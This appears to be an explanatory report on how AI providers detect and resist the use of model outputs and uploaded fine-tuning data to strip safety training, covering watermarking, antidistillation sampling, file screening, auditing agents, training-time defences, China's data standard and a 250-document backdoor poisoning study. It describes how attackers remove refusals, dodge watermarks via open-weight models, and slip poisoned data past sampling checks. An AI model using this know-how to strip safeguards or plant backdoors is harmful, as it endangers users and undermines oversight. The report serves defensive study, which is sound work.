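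Some of the signals from the distillation campaigns would still help. Payments and metadata can link accounts that divide a small collection among them. Repeated structure may also help if another model writes the requests, as in *Shadow Alignment*, where a model wrote questions from the headings of a provider's own list of forbidden uses. Few ordinary users would work through such a list in order. This is an inference from how researchers build their datasets, because no provider seems to have described catching an attacker this way. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers seven kinds of misuse, but not collecting harmful answers as training data.

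Detection is harder because legitimate researchers who test a model's safeguards or build a classifier also send many harmful requests on purpose. A provider may want to approve these researchers in advance, but special access can attract fraud. Anthropic found that people setting up false accounts most often exploited its arrangements for educational users, security researchers and startups, and it now checks applicants more strictly.

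Classifying exchanges for harm can also miss outputs that are useful for harmful training. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that training on outputs that look harmless can still raise a model's harmful abilities.

### Watermarks and the traces they leave

If detection fails, the provider may still be able to show later that someone trained a model on its outputs. One method is to watermark the text, which means adding a statistical pattern that readers don't notice. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, studied a common design that works as the model writes:

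1. Before each new token, the software combines the last few tokens with a secret key and uses the result to start a random number generator.
2. The random numbers select a fixed share of the vocabulary, γ, as the "green list" for that position. Different preceding tokens give a different list.
3. The software raises the scores of the green tokens, so the model chooses them more often than it otherwise would.

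In the experiments, the green list held a quarter of the vocabulary, and the software multiplied the weight of each green token by about 20. If the green tokens originally had 25% of the probability, the multiplication raises their share to about 87%. When the model is almost certain of the next word, the change makes little difference, so predictable text carries a weaker mark.

Anyone with the key can rebuild the green lists and count how many tokens in a text are green. Unmarked text should contain about γT green tokens out of T. For a count of g, the test statistic is

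z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance predicts, and the denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation. Take 10,000 tokens with γ = 0.25 and 2,700 green ones. Chance predicts 2,500, with a typical deviation of √1,875, or about 43.3, so

z = (2,700 − 2,500) / 43.3 ≈ 4.6

Only about two in a million unmarked texts would produce a value this high by chance. The z value also depends heavily on the length of the text. At 1,000 tokens, the same 27% share of green tokens gives a z of only about 1.5, which happens by chance about 7% of the time.

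The pattern can survive in a model trained on the text. Training makes the exact tokens of each response more probable, and unusually many of the tokens in watermarked responses are green. The target model therefore develops a slight preference for green tokens after word sequences that appeared in its training data. It doesn't learn the key or the general rule, so its choices after other sequences are unrelated to the green lists.

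This makes the trace too weak to find by checking a few of the target's answers. Sander and colleagues instead recreate the situations in which the trace should appear. If the target's weights are open, they feed it watermarked text from the generator and check which token it predicts at each position. If the target only returns text, they prompt it to write, then score only the word sequences that are common in the generator's outputs. Either way, they may need to examine millions of tokens.

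To avoid overstating the evidence, the researchers count each short sequence only once, because 50 repeats of the same phrase are not independent. They also skip sequences that already appear in the text given to the target, because the target may be copying them.

To test the method, Sander and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter chat model write 100,000 instruction-response pairs, about 14 million tokens. They trained another 7-billion-parameter model on mixtures of watermarked and unwatermarked pairs. When 5% of the data was watermarked, the open-weight test detected it with a p-value below 0.00001, meaning that a model not trained on watermarked data would produce such a strong result less than once in 100,000 tests.

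The evidence gets much stronger if the provider knows which outputs to check. Sander and colleagues varied the share of the provider's retained text that had gone into the 5%. When that share was 0.1%, the average result corresponded to a p-value of about 1 in 600,000. At 10%, it was below 1 in 10³⁰. A provider that has already linked a group of suspicious accounts can therefore run a far more sensitive test than one that has to consider all its customers.

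Such a test might help settle disputes like the one over Kimi K3, whose parameters are public. It would work only if Claude's outputs carried a watermark when the distillation took place, and an independent examiner would need the key to check the result.

Harmful datasets are harder to detect because they are small. In the experiment, 5% of the data was 5,000 pairs, or about 700,000 tokens. A set of 500 similar pairs would have only about 70,000 tokens. All 500 might be watermarked, which would help, but a trace that is detectable with 5,000 pairs may not be detectable with 500. The provider also needs access to the target model, which an attacker who trains a private copy has no reason to give.

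Watermarking doesn't make the data less useful for training either. In the same experiment, models trained on fully watermarked pairs averaged 15.7 across four tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, and models trained on unwatermarked pairs averaged 15.8. Watermarking can provide evidence after an attack and perhaps discourage a company that fears exposure, but it can't stop the attack from working.

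### Making outputs bad to train on

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) tries to make the generator's answers poor training data for other models, while keeping them useful to readers, by changing how the generator chooses its words.

The provider doesn't know which model a distiller will train, so it uses a small stand-in, the proxy. It picks a task to protect, such as solving mathematics problems, and calculates which small change to the proxy's parameters would make the proxy worse at that task. It keeps both the original proxy and a copy with that change. If the changed copy gives a token a higher probability than the original does, training on that token should push a model in the same harmful direction, so the generator chooses it a little more often.

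For each possible next token, the weight is

weight = exp(log p / τ + λΔ)

where p is the generator's normal probability for the token and τ is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of words more or less random. Δ is the difference between the two proxies' log probabilities for the token, divided by the size of the parameter change. The provider sets λ to decide how strongly to interfere, and at λ = 0 the generator behaves normally.

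Suppose τ is 1 and only two tokens are possible, with normal probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If λΔ is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second, their weights become 0.6 and about 0.66. The generator now chooses the second token 52% of the time instead of 40%. One such change may not matter to a reader, but thousands of them affect a model trained on the text.

Providers can also alter a model's outputs to make them less useful for training another model. In tests on math problems, a method by Savani and colleagues left the trained model less accurate than it had been before distillation, while the generator still solved 70% of the problems. Making the generator's choices more random had the same effect on the trained model only when the generator's accuracy fell to 20%. Savani and colleagues' method still substantially reduces the generator's accuracy, however. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation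 Defense?* (2026) estimates that the trained model loses about 40% of its accuracy and the generator about 20%.

Few providers would accept a loss like that for all their customers. They could follow the agencies' advice and alter answers only for suspected distillers, but a false positive would then be more serious than a wrongly blocked request, because the customer may rely on a subtly worse answer without knowing it was altered.

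The protection may also be temporary. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that such defences tend to fail if the trained model later goes through reinforcement learning.

In the mathematics tests, the proxy and the trained model came from different families, which suggests that a provider doesn't have to guess the distiller's model exactly. But mathematics depends on accurate reasoning, whereas unaligned data can remove a model's refusals even when many of its answers are wrong. Making the answers less accurate would therefore do little to protect those refusals. The method works with any measurable ability, so a provider could instead try to make harmful answers poor at teaching compliance. That would be an odd use of it, because a provider that can recognise a harmful answer can simply withhold it.

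### Generators that nobody monitors

All these measures depend on the provider controlling the model. An attacker who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on private hardware has no account to ban and leaves no record of requests, payments or timing for anyone to compare. The attacker also controls how the model chooses its words, so they can leave out a watermark or antidistillation sampling.

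Developers could try to build a watermark into a model's parameters before releasing it. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that models can learn to produce watermarked text without special software, but that fine-tuning them on normal text removes this ability. People already fine-tune and edit open models to remove their refusals, and the same methods might remove a learned watermark.

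In the US advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI accuse Moonshot of distilling models that include gpt-oss-20b, the smaller version of OpenAI's open-weight model. Anyone with suitable hardware can run gpt-oss-20b without OpenAI's knowledge, so OpenAI couldn't have monitored its use as a generator.

Harmful training data is easier to produce in private than the data the distillers wanted. A company trying to match the most capable models needs their answers, and those models are available only through their providers. An attacker who wants to remove a model's refusals can generate the data with a much weaker model, and many suitable ones are already public.

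Monitoring hosted generators is therefore most useful against people who want knowledge that open models don't yet have. In hacking, open models are now only months behind hosted ones. Someone who only wants the trained model to comply with harmful requests doesn't need a hosted generator, but if they want to train a hosted model, they still have to send the finished training pairs to its provider.

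## How a fine-tuning service checks uploaded data

After an attacker uploads training pairs to a hosted fine-tuning service, the provider has several chances to stop the attack. OpenAI's checks failed to stop Qi and colleagues' harmful uploads in 2023, but its fine-tuning service, which is about to close, now screens both the uploaded file and the trained model.

### Who can still fine-tune OpenAI's models

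OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service to new organisations on 7 May 2026. On 2 July it also excluded organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will lose the ability to start new jobs on 6 January 2027, according to OpenAI's published timetable.

OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning* lists three models that customers can train on example answers: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027, along with every customer's fine-tuned version of them. Someone who trained GPT-4.1 on the last possible day would have little more than a week to use it. These models date from 2025 and are probably less capable than recent open-weight models such as GLM-5.3, so an attacker who only wants answers has little reason to use the service now.

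Microsoft has run a similar pair of checks on its Azure cloud service. It first screens the training data. If it finds harmful content above a set severity, it fails the job and doesn't charge the customer. If the data passes, Microsoft tests the trained model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it.

### From upload to use

A job at OpenAI goes through five stages:

1. The customer uploads a file of at least 10 examples. OpenAI recommends starting with 50.
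2. OpenAI screens the file and may block it.
3. OpenAI trains the model.
4. OpenAI tests the trained model in 13 categories, including hate, instructions for self-harm and advice on illegal acts. If too many answers in any category fail, it blocks the model and tells the customer which categories were responsible.
5. The customer uses the model on OpenAI's servers, where OpenAI can monitor it or switch it off.

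Qi and colleagues' smallest attack used the minimum of 10 examples, so a file's size is a poor indicator of how dangerous it is.

The best public evidence of how the file check works is an error message that customers have posted on OpenAI's forum. According to the message, the file is rejected because it has "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or is meant to produce outputs that would violate them. The first reason implies a threshold for violating examples, and the second implies a judgment about what the file as a whole would teach a model.

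Customers can screen their own data first with OpenAI's free moderation model, but its accuracy varies by subject. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) scores the model in each category on how well it finds harmful text without flagging harmless text, where 1 is perfect. The model scores 0.950 for sexual content, 0.747 for advice on illegal acts and 0.673 for instructions for self-harm. The two lower scores matter more here, because unaligned pairs often consist of instructions. The tests date from the model's release in September 2024.

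A refusal can also trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content, as OpenAI warns in its moderation guide. A simple filter could therefore flag aligned data as an attack, even when a company uploads it to make its model safer. OpenAI advises developers to treat moderation scores as signals and not to block content automatically because of them.

Several customers believe that OpenAI wrongly rejected their jobs. *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* reports that the free moderation tool flagged hardly anything in a file that the service then blocked. *Fine-tuning blocked* describes a file that the service rejected for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models but accepted for GPT-3.5. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a model failed the safety tests after training on data that had passed before, and a reply says that OpenAI had since made a change to prevent this.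 *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* describes a job that trained for 47 minutes and then failed because of an internal error in the safety test.

Outsiders can't inspect these files, so some of the rejections may have been correct. But if the reports are accurate, passing the free tool is a poor predictor of passing the service's own check.

Unlike screening the file, testing the trained model can reveal that it no longer refuses harmful requests, whatever the data looked like. But a model trained on bad advice about ordinary subjects may still refuse harmful requests and pass the test.

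Once the model is in use, a developer can ask for moderation scores on each request and answer. The scores don't block the answer, and if the developer displays it word by word, they arrive only when it is complete. They help honest developers protect their users, but a malicious customer wouldn't ask for them, so the provider needs its own monitoring.

### How many flags should block a file

A service that blocked every file with a single flagged example would reject most large harmless files. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless examples and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one flag in a harmless file of 1,000 examples is

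1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.63

or 63%. The service therefore needs a threshold. If it blocks files of this size only when they have five or more flags, it will wrongly block about 0.4% of the harmless ones.

A threshold also makes a weak classifier more useful. The best moderation tool that Qi and colleagues tried flagged only 27 of their 100 harmful examples, but a harmless file of that size would produce far fewer flags by chance.

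Smaller files need a lower threshold. Only about one in 22,000 harmless files of 10 examples would get two or more false flags, so two flags are enough to justify blocking a file of this size. A classifier with a 27% chance of catching each harmful example would then block about 80% of 10-example files in which every example is harmful.

Counting flags works less well when a large file contains only a few harmful examples, because the false flags may outnumber the true ones. The service then has to examine the flagged examples themselves.

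It is also optimistic to assume that errors are independent. A file usually covers one subject, and a classifier that misjudges one example may misjudge hundreds like it, as Llama Guard 4 did with prudent financial advice. A service can reduce this problem by measuring false flags separately for medicine, law, finance and security, and sending files on subjects with high false-flag rates to a reviewer.

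### Rare attackers and false alarms

Even a good threshold produces mostly false alarms if attackers are rare. Suppose a service handles 10,000 jobs, of which 20 are malicious, and its check catches 95% of malicious jobs while wrongly flagging 1% of the others:

true alarms = 20 × 0.95 = 19

false alarms = 9,980 × 0.01 ≈ 100

Only about 16% of the flagged jobs are malicious. If the service blocked them all automatically, it would turn away about five honest customers for every attacker it stopped. Having a specialist spend an hour reviewing each job would take about 119 hours.

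Reducing false alarms would help more than improving detection. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce only about 10 false alarms, and roughly two-thirds of flagged jobs would be malicious. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would catch just one more malicious job.

Identity checks can help a service decide which jobs to screen. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 jobs come from new customers whose identity the service hasn't confirmed, and these include 15 of the 20 malicious jobs. Screening only this group would produce about 14 true alarms and 10 false ones. But it would miss the five malicious jobs from established customers, so it would be safer to run a light check on every job and save the more intensive one for the riskier group.

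If identity checks instead keep some attackers out, the service would be safer, but a smaller share of its alarms would be real. For example, halving the malicious jobs to 10 would leave 9 or 10 true alarms and about 100 false ones.

OpenAI's current rules work partly like an identity check, since every remaining customer has a history with the service that reviewers can compare with a new upload. But the person uploading may not be the account's owner, who may be reselling access, as in the campaigns against Claude.

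### Auditing agents

Reviewing every suspicious job by hand would be slow, so Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave the task to a language model. Their agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4, examines a job after training but before the customer can use the result. It can:

- read individual training examples;
- get a summary of the whole file, which other models prepare in sections;
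- send the same request to the original model and the trained one, and compare the answers;
- run the test of 330 harmful requests that Qi and colleagues used, either in its standard form or adapted to a suspected attack;
- write and run short programs.

The agent decides which tools to use and in what order. After about 20 steps, it gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10, with reasons. The service sets the score at which it treats a job as malicious.

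The researchers tested eight attacks from earlier work, all of which had passed OpenAI's existing checks. The attacks included insecure code, coded text and a file in which 1% of the data was adversarial. The five harmless jobs used a popular set of general instructions, a collection of helpful answers, questions about proteins, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code that the user had openly requested for teaching. The researchers ran 20 separate audits of each job with each set of tools.

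The table shows the percentage of audits of malicious jobs that raised an alarm, at three false-positive rates. In the last row, a lead agent reads the reports of ten ordinary audits, investigates further if necessary and gives the final score.

| What the agent could use | 0% false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harm test | 0.6 | 19.4 | 29.4 |
| Training examples | 18.1 | 23.1 | 43.1 |
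| Training examples and both models | 5.6 | 20.3 | 40.4 |
| The same, with the adapted harm test | 45.3 | 47.7 | 57.6 |
| All tools | 6.2 | 56.2 | 60.1 |
| Training examples and both models, with a lead agent | 49.4 | 50.7 | 55.8 |

The standard test did poorly because many of the altered models behave badly only in particular circumstances. An agent that has read the training data can guess those circumstances and question the model accordingly. With all the tools, the agent detected each attack at least some of the time. The summary of the whole file helped it find the small share of adversarial examples, which it would probably have missed by sampling.

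The table's 1% false-positive rate is very uncertain because it represents one false alarm in 100 audits of harmless jobs. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 5%. A threshold strict enough to exclude that one alarm would reduce detection with all tools from 56.2% to 6.2%. The 100 audits also covered only five different jobs, whereas a real service would receive thousands of different files.

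Some of the high scores for harmless jobs were partly justified. For example, the model trained on Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers weren't very useful. Egler and colleagues also point out that a capable agent can sometimes get harmful answers from a harmless model, so giving it more tools can lead to more false alarms. Access to the original model is important because a service needs to know whether training made the model more harmful.

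At 56.2% detection and 1% false positives, the 10,000 jobs in the earlier example would produce about 11 true alarms and 100 false ones. That is too unreliable to block jobs automatically, but it could help a reviewer choose which cases to examine and would provide a written explanation for each. The lead agent is a good option where false alarms cause serious problems, although it needs ten ordinary audits for every job.

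The detection rate was measured on attacks chosen to be hard to detect. Plain unaligned pairs should be easier to catch, since both the file and the model's answers would reveal them. Claude Sonnet 4 is also an old model, and a newer one might do better. But attackers can adapt, and Egler and colleagues expect that a sophisticated attacker might find a way to mislead the agent.

### Harmful passages inside ordinary examples

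A filter that gives each training example a single label can miss a harmful passage in an otherwise ordinary example. Deleting the whole example would also discard its useful part. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training method that makes the decision separately for each token.

Their method, Dual-Reference SFT, compares two fixed models. One still has its safety training and the other has lost it. On ordinary text, the two give similar probabilities to the next token. On a harmful answer, the unsafe model gives the next token a much higher probability, especially near the beginning. If s is the safe model's probability for a token and u is the unsafe model's, the token's influence on training is approximately

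weight ≈ the smaller of 1 and 2s / (s + u)

When the two models give a token the same probability, the weight is 1 and the customer's model learns from the token normally. If the safe model gives a token a probability of 0.02 and the unsafe model gives it 0.18, the weight is 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.2, so the token has a fifth of its usual influence. The service doesn't have to know in advance where the harmful passage is.

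The researchers tested three small chat models, each on three datasets that combined harmful material with mathematics problems or conversation summaries. The models complied with an average of 69% of harmful requests after ordinary training and 32% after training with the new method. The average score on the customer's task fell from 57.1 to 55.4.

Results varied widely between models and datasets. With one mathematics dataset, compliance fell from 42.2% to 1.3% for Llama 2 but only from 91.5% to 42.0% for Gemma 3. With the summaries, Gemma still complied with 75.4% of harmful requests. The method worked much better when the harmful pairs were separate examples, reducing average compliance from 91% to 3% on one dataset and from 64% to 13% on another.

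The service has to keep an unsafe model for the comparison, and the protection depends on what that model has learned. An and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in probabilities disappears if an attack involves a type of harm that the unsafe model handles much like the safe one. For the same reason, the method probably wouldn't detect false answers about cooking or arithmetic, which safety training doesn't specifically teach a model to avoid. Running two extra models over the data also takes some computation, though An and colleagues describe it as small compared with full fine-tuning.

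The comparison might also help with review. A service could highlight the lowest-weight tokens and show a specialist the relevant passage instead of the whole file.

### Antibody: reducing the influence of harmful examples

*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) notes that data can weaken a model's safety even when it isn't overtly harmful. A service may therefore want a training method that limits the damage from data its filters miss.

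*Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) changes the model before the customer's data arrives and then changes the fine-tuning. In the first stage, the provider trains the model to refuse and looks for parameters around which the loss on harmful answers is nearly flat, so that each harmful example changes the model less. The provider also simulates a small harmful update and trains the model to keep refusing after it.

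In the second stage, the provider compares two probabilities for each example:

score = log [p(customer's answer | request) / p(standard refusal | request)]

A model with good safety training should consider a refusal relatively likely after a harmful request, so the example gets a low score. The provider turns the scores in each small batch into weights that add up to 1:

weight of example i = exp(score_i / τ) / Σ exp(score_j / τ)

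where the sum covers the whole batch and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. If a batch had two examples with scores of 2 and −1, and τ was 1, their weights would be about 95% and 5%. Ordinary training would weight them equally.

The main test used Llama 2 7B and customer files in which 20% of the examples were harmful. The table compares Antibody with ordinary training and with Booster, the earlier defence that also appears in TamperBench. All figures are percentages.

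| Customer's task | Harmful answers, ordinary | Harmful answers, Booster | Harmful answers, Antibody | Task score, ordinary | Task score, Booster | Task score, Antibody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | 36.29 | 14.31 | 1.48 | 92.70 | 92.59 | 93.55 |
| Sorting news stories | 34.57 | 15.88 | 1.24 | 85.40 | 86.70 | 87.30 |
| Mathematics | 23.94 | 9.06 | 1.24 | 10.90 | 16.27 | 15.07 |
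| General instructions | 39.48 | 36.91 | 24.18 | 61.43 | 65.24 | 58.10 |
| Average | 33.57 | 19.04 | 7.04 | 62.61 | 65.20 | 63.51 |

On the three narrow tasks, Antibody almost eliminated harmful answers, and the model learned at least as well as with ordinary training. When the model was trained on general instructions, nearly a quarter of its answers to harmful requests were still harmful, and its task score fell by more than three points. This may be partly because the model went through that dataset 100 times, compared with 20 for the others. The researchers ran this test only once.

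In a separate experiment on mathematics, the flatter loss reduced harmful answers from 23.94% to 13.02% and raised accuracy from 10.90% to 16.00%. Adding the weights reduced harmful answers further, to 4.44%, but lowered accuracy to 13.83%, presumably because the model also learned less from some useful examples. When the model was also trained to keep refusing after a simulated attack, harmful answers fell to 1.24% and accuracy rose to 15.07%.

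Because the weights always add up to 1, a batch with only harmful examples still has its full total weight, so the flatter loss has to provide the protection. Nguyen and colleagues varied the harmful share from zero to 25%, and harmful answers stayed below 1.3%. That suits a service whose file check already rejects wholly harmful uploads. However, the test has the same weakness as the tests of several earlier defences, because the harmful training examples, the test requests and the judge all came from BeaverTails or its creators.

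### SafeHold: practising refusal during training

In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) tested their method, SafeHold, on files in which every example was harmful. SafeHold makes the model practise refusing at every training step, using eight harmful requests and one standard refusal that the provider has chosen. It doesn't try to identify the harmful examples in the files.

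The method addresses a weakness in defences that protect only the start of an answer. The researchers found 32 requests for which one fine-tuned coding model initially assigned a probability of at least 90% to refusing. For 22 of them, the model still went on to write harmful content.

At each step, the provider minimises

total loss = customer's loss + 0.6 × anchoring loss + 1.0 × refusal loss

The anchoring loss measures how far the model's probabilities for the first token have moved from those of the original model. The refusal loss is the usual training loss on the standard refusal, averaged over all its tokens. Training on the customer's data still makes harmful answers more likely, but the other two terms counteract this.

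The researchers trained five open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful pairs and tested them on requests for malicious code. The models complied with 52.03% of requests before this training and an average of 95.08% after ordinary training. With SafeHold, they complied with 23.05%, less than before the attack. The best of five competing defences left compliance at 47.37%. Even with SafeHold, Mistral 7B complied with about 32% to 45% of requests, depending on the test.

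Both safety terms were necessary. Compliance was 71.91% with anchoring alone and 43.34% with the refusal loss alone. Combining anchoring with practice on only the first token of the refusal gave 61.68%. A second pass through the harmful data reduced compliance from 36.33% to 23.05%, because each additional harmful step also included more practice at refusing.

The test does not show how well a model trained with SafeHold would learn a customer's task, because the customer's file contained no useful examples. The scores show only that the models kept their existing skills. They solved 48.41% of a set of programming problems after training with SafeHold, compared with 41.95% before training and 38.17% after training without a defense. To measure useful learning, a provider would have to repeat the test with files that mix harmful pairs and real work.

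Tian and colleagues also report that SafeHold's models refused only 2.73% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 58.95% for the undefended models. This comparison is difficult to trust because such a high refusal rate is surprising for models that complied with nearly every request for malicious code. The original models' rate of 4.34% is a more useful reference.

The settings also need care. On one model, average compliance was 34.75% with the standard weight on the refusal loss, but 69.65% when the researchers halved the weight and 59.19% when they doubled it. A service that offers several models would probably have to tune the settings for each one. Training would also take more computation, because each step in these experiments processed eight safety requests alongside one customer example.

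A provider that measures only refusals might choose a different defence from one that also examines what the model writes when it doesn't refuse. When Akram and colleagues compared methods, combining Booster with Vaccine produced the least harmful content, but a version with Booster alone kept the highest refusal rate, at 50%. They used only ten requests and one run of each method, so the difference may be due to chance.

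## China's standard for inspecting training data

While a fine-tuning service inspects the files its customers send, China has set out how a company should inspect all the data it trains a model on, with numerical limits on harmful content. These checks are good at measuring how much harmful material a large collection contains, but bad at finding a few hundred dangerous documents. According to a 2025 experiment, a few hundred documents can be enough to plant hidden behaviour in a model.

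### Whom the rules bind

The binding rules are in the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). They cover organisations and individuals that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface. They exempt companies, universities and similar bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. Providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must also carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities.

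The measures require lawful sources and good-quality data but set no numerical requirements. TC260, the committee responsible for China's national cybersecurity standards, provided those in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document also known as TC260-003. That document became the basis of a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, published under the same title by the State Administration for Market Regulation (2025). The standard took effect on 1 November 2025.

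The T in GB/T means the standard is recommended, so departing from it is not in itself illegal. But one of the standard's stated purposes is to support the filing and testing of services, so companies have a strong reason to follow it. CSET, which translated the 2025 standard, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are when Chinese companies are competing fiercely to release new models.

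### What a company has to check

The company first checks each source of data, which may be a website, a supplier or an open dataset. It tests a random sample before collecting anything and another afterwards. If more than 5% of either sample is "illegal and unhealthy", a Chinese legal term for a long list of prohibited or undesirable material, the company may not use the source. It must then filter all the data it has kept, using methods such as keywords, classifiers and human spot checks.

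The table shows the main thresholds in the 2025 standard. Training data or an answer passes if it contains none of the risks on the standard's list.

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source | Random sample, size not fixed | At most 5% illegal or unhealthy |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% pass |
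| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the total | At least 98% pass |
| The model's answers | 1,000 test questions | At least 90% pass |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

In 2024 the sampling figures for training data were requirements in the main text. The 2025 standard moves them to an appendix of reference methods, but a companion standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), repeats them in its main text. A company would therefore be unwise to treat them as optional.

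Fine-tuning data gets closer attention. Under the 2025 standard, people check a sample from each batch of ordinary labelled examples, and the company must discard the whole batch if they find illegal or unhealthy content. At least one reviewer must approve every example intended to make the model safer. The companion standard also calls for a sample of at least 10% or 1,000 items from the filtered fine-tuning data, and that sample must contain no known risks. This is much stricter than a 96% pass rate, but if 10 pairs in a set of 10,000 were harmful, a sample of 1,000 would still miss all of them about 35% of the time.

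The 5% limit could also hinder defenders. Read literally, it would stop a company from collecting BeaverTails, even to teach a model what to refuse, because more than half of that dataset's entries are labeled unsafe.

Companies must keep records of where their data came from. For purchased data, they need a contract and the supplier's commitments about source, quality and safety, which they must review. For users' conversations, they need proof of permission. For data written by another AI service, the companion standard requires them to record the service's provider and version, the date, and an identifier for the data. The companion standard also requires companies to check model-written data for false information, which is relevant to the bad advice that causes emergent misalignment.

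With such records, a company that found unaligned pairs could trace them to a supplier and remove everything else from the same source. But a dishonest supplier could name the wrong generator.

### Which harms count

The 2025 standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern "socialist core values", nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations and seven are violations of other people's rights. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful content in sensitive services such as medical information. The 5% limit on sources applies to the first 29.

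Some of the risks concern physical or criminal harm, such as promoting terrorism or violence and endangering someone's physical or mental health. Breaches of privacy and trade secrets can also be crimes. Other risks concern political control of speech. These include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, and undermining national unity or social stability. "False and harmful information" could cover either a fake cure or a news report that the government dislikes.

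None of the 31 mentions malware, fraud or weapons, so a reviewer would have to put instructions for them under a broader heading, such as content prohibited by law. The 2024 document told companies to watch for models that could help write malware or create biological or chemical weapons, but the 2025 standard omits that passage.

The suggested tools have a similar emphasis. The keyword list should contain at least 10,000 terms, with at least 200 for each risk to core values and 100 for each form of discrimination, but there is no minimum for content that endangers health. Similarly, the questions a model should refuse need to cover only core values and discrimination, although the classifiers should cover all 31 risks.

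A single pass rate for so many risks is hard to interpret, because if 2% of a sample fails, the failures could all be copyright problems or all be instructions for violence. To judge whether a corpus could weaken a model's refusals, a reviewer would need separate figures for each kind of harm.

### What a sample of 4,000 can find

A sample of 4,000 items gives a good estimate of the overall share of harmful content. The 96% rule allows up to 160 failures. A corpus that was 5% harmful would produce about 200 failures on average and pass only about 0.2% of the time, while one that was 3% harmful would almost always pass. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every harmful item.

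Rare documents are a different problem. Suppose a corpus of one million documents contains 250 harmful ones, or 0.025%. A random sample of 4,000 will contain one on average, and the chance that it contains none is

(1 − 0.00025)^4,000 ≈ 0.37

or 37%. Even when the sample includes one, the corpus passes easily, because 99.975% of it is clean. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the company would have to sample about 12,000 documents, and it would also need a rule for acting on a single discovery.

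The automatic check covers far more documents. A 10% sample of the same corpus would be 100,000 documents, including about 25 of the 250, and would almost never miss all of them. But the 98% rule allows 2,000 failures in a sample that size, so 25 would not change the result.

Filtering the whole corpus offers better protection than inspecting either sample. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of the harmful documents and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. It would remove 225 of the 250 harmful documents, along with about 5,000 harmless ones. A false alarm usually removes just one document out of a million, while at a fine-tuning service it could turn away an honest customer, so the company can set a much lower threshold for flagging than such a service could. The 25 harmful documents the classifier missed would probably be the ones that look least harmful.

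### A backdoor from 250 documents

The number 250 comes from an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data to create a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. The trigger made the model write gibberish.

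Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than the percentage. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

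For the model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If the other documents were about as long, the corpus would contain roughly 155 million documents. A sample of 4,000 would then include a poisoned one less than 1% of the time.

A content filter might not catch these documents either. They combined ordinary text with the trigger and random words, and gibberish isn't one of the 31 risks.

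In a second experiment, closer to the attacks with unaligned data, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Again, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned pairs. For Llama, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. The clean data included as many refusals as poisoned pairs, so the model learned to refuse harmful requests without the trigger and answer them with it.

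The poisoned pairs in this experiment contained openly harmful answers, so a harmfulness classifier would have a fair chance of finding them. If it missed them, the standard's refusal test probably wouldn't reveal the poisoning, because its 300 questions are unlikely to include the trigger.

The 2025 standard tells companies to inspect their models regularly for backdoors and deal with any they find, for instance by further fine-tuning. It doesn't explain how to find them. The companion standard recommends screening the data for poisoning, but makes this an optional part of the assessment.

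Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages that make the model a safe assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. They did not train any model with more than 13 billion parameters from scratch. More complicated behaviour might also need more documents. They inserted the documents themselves, so the study does not show that an outsider could get 250 of them past a developer's collection and filtering.

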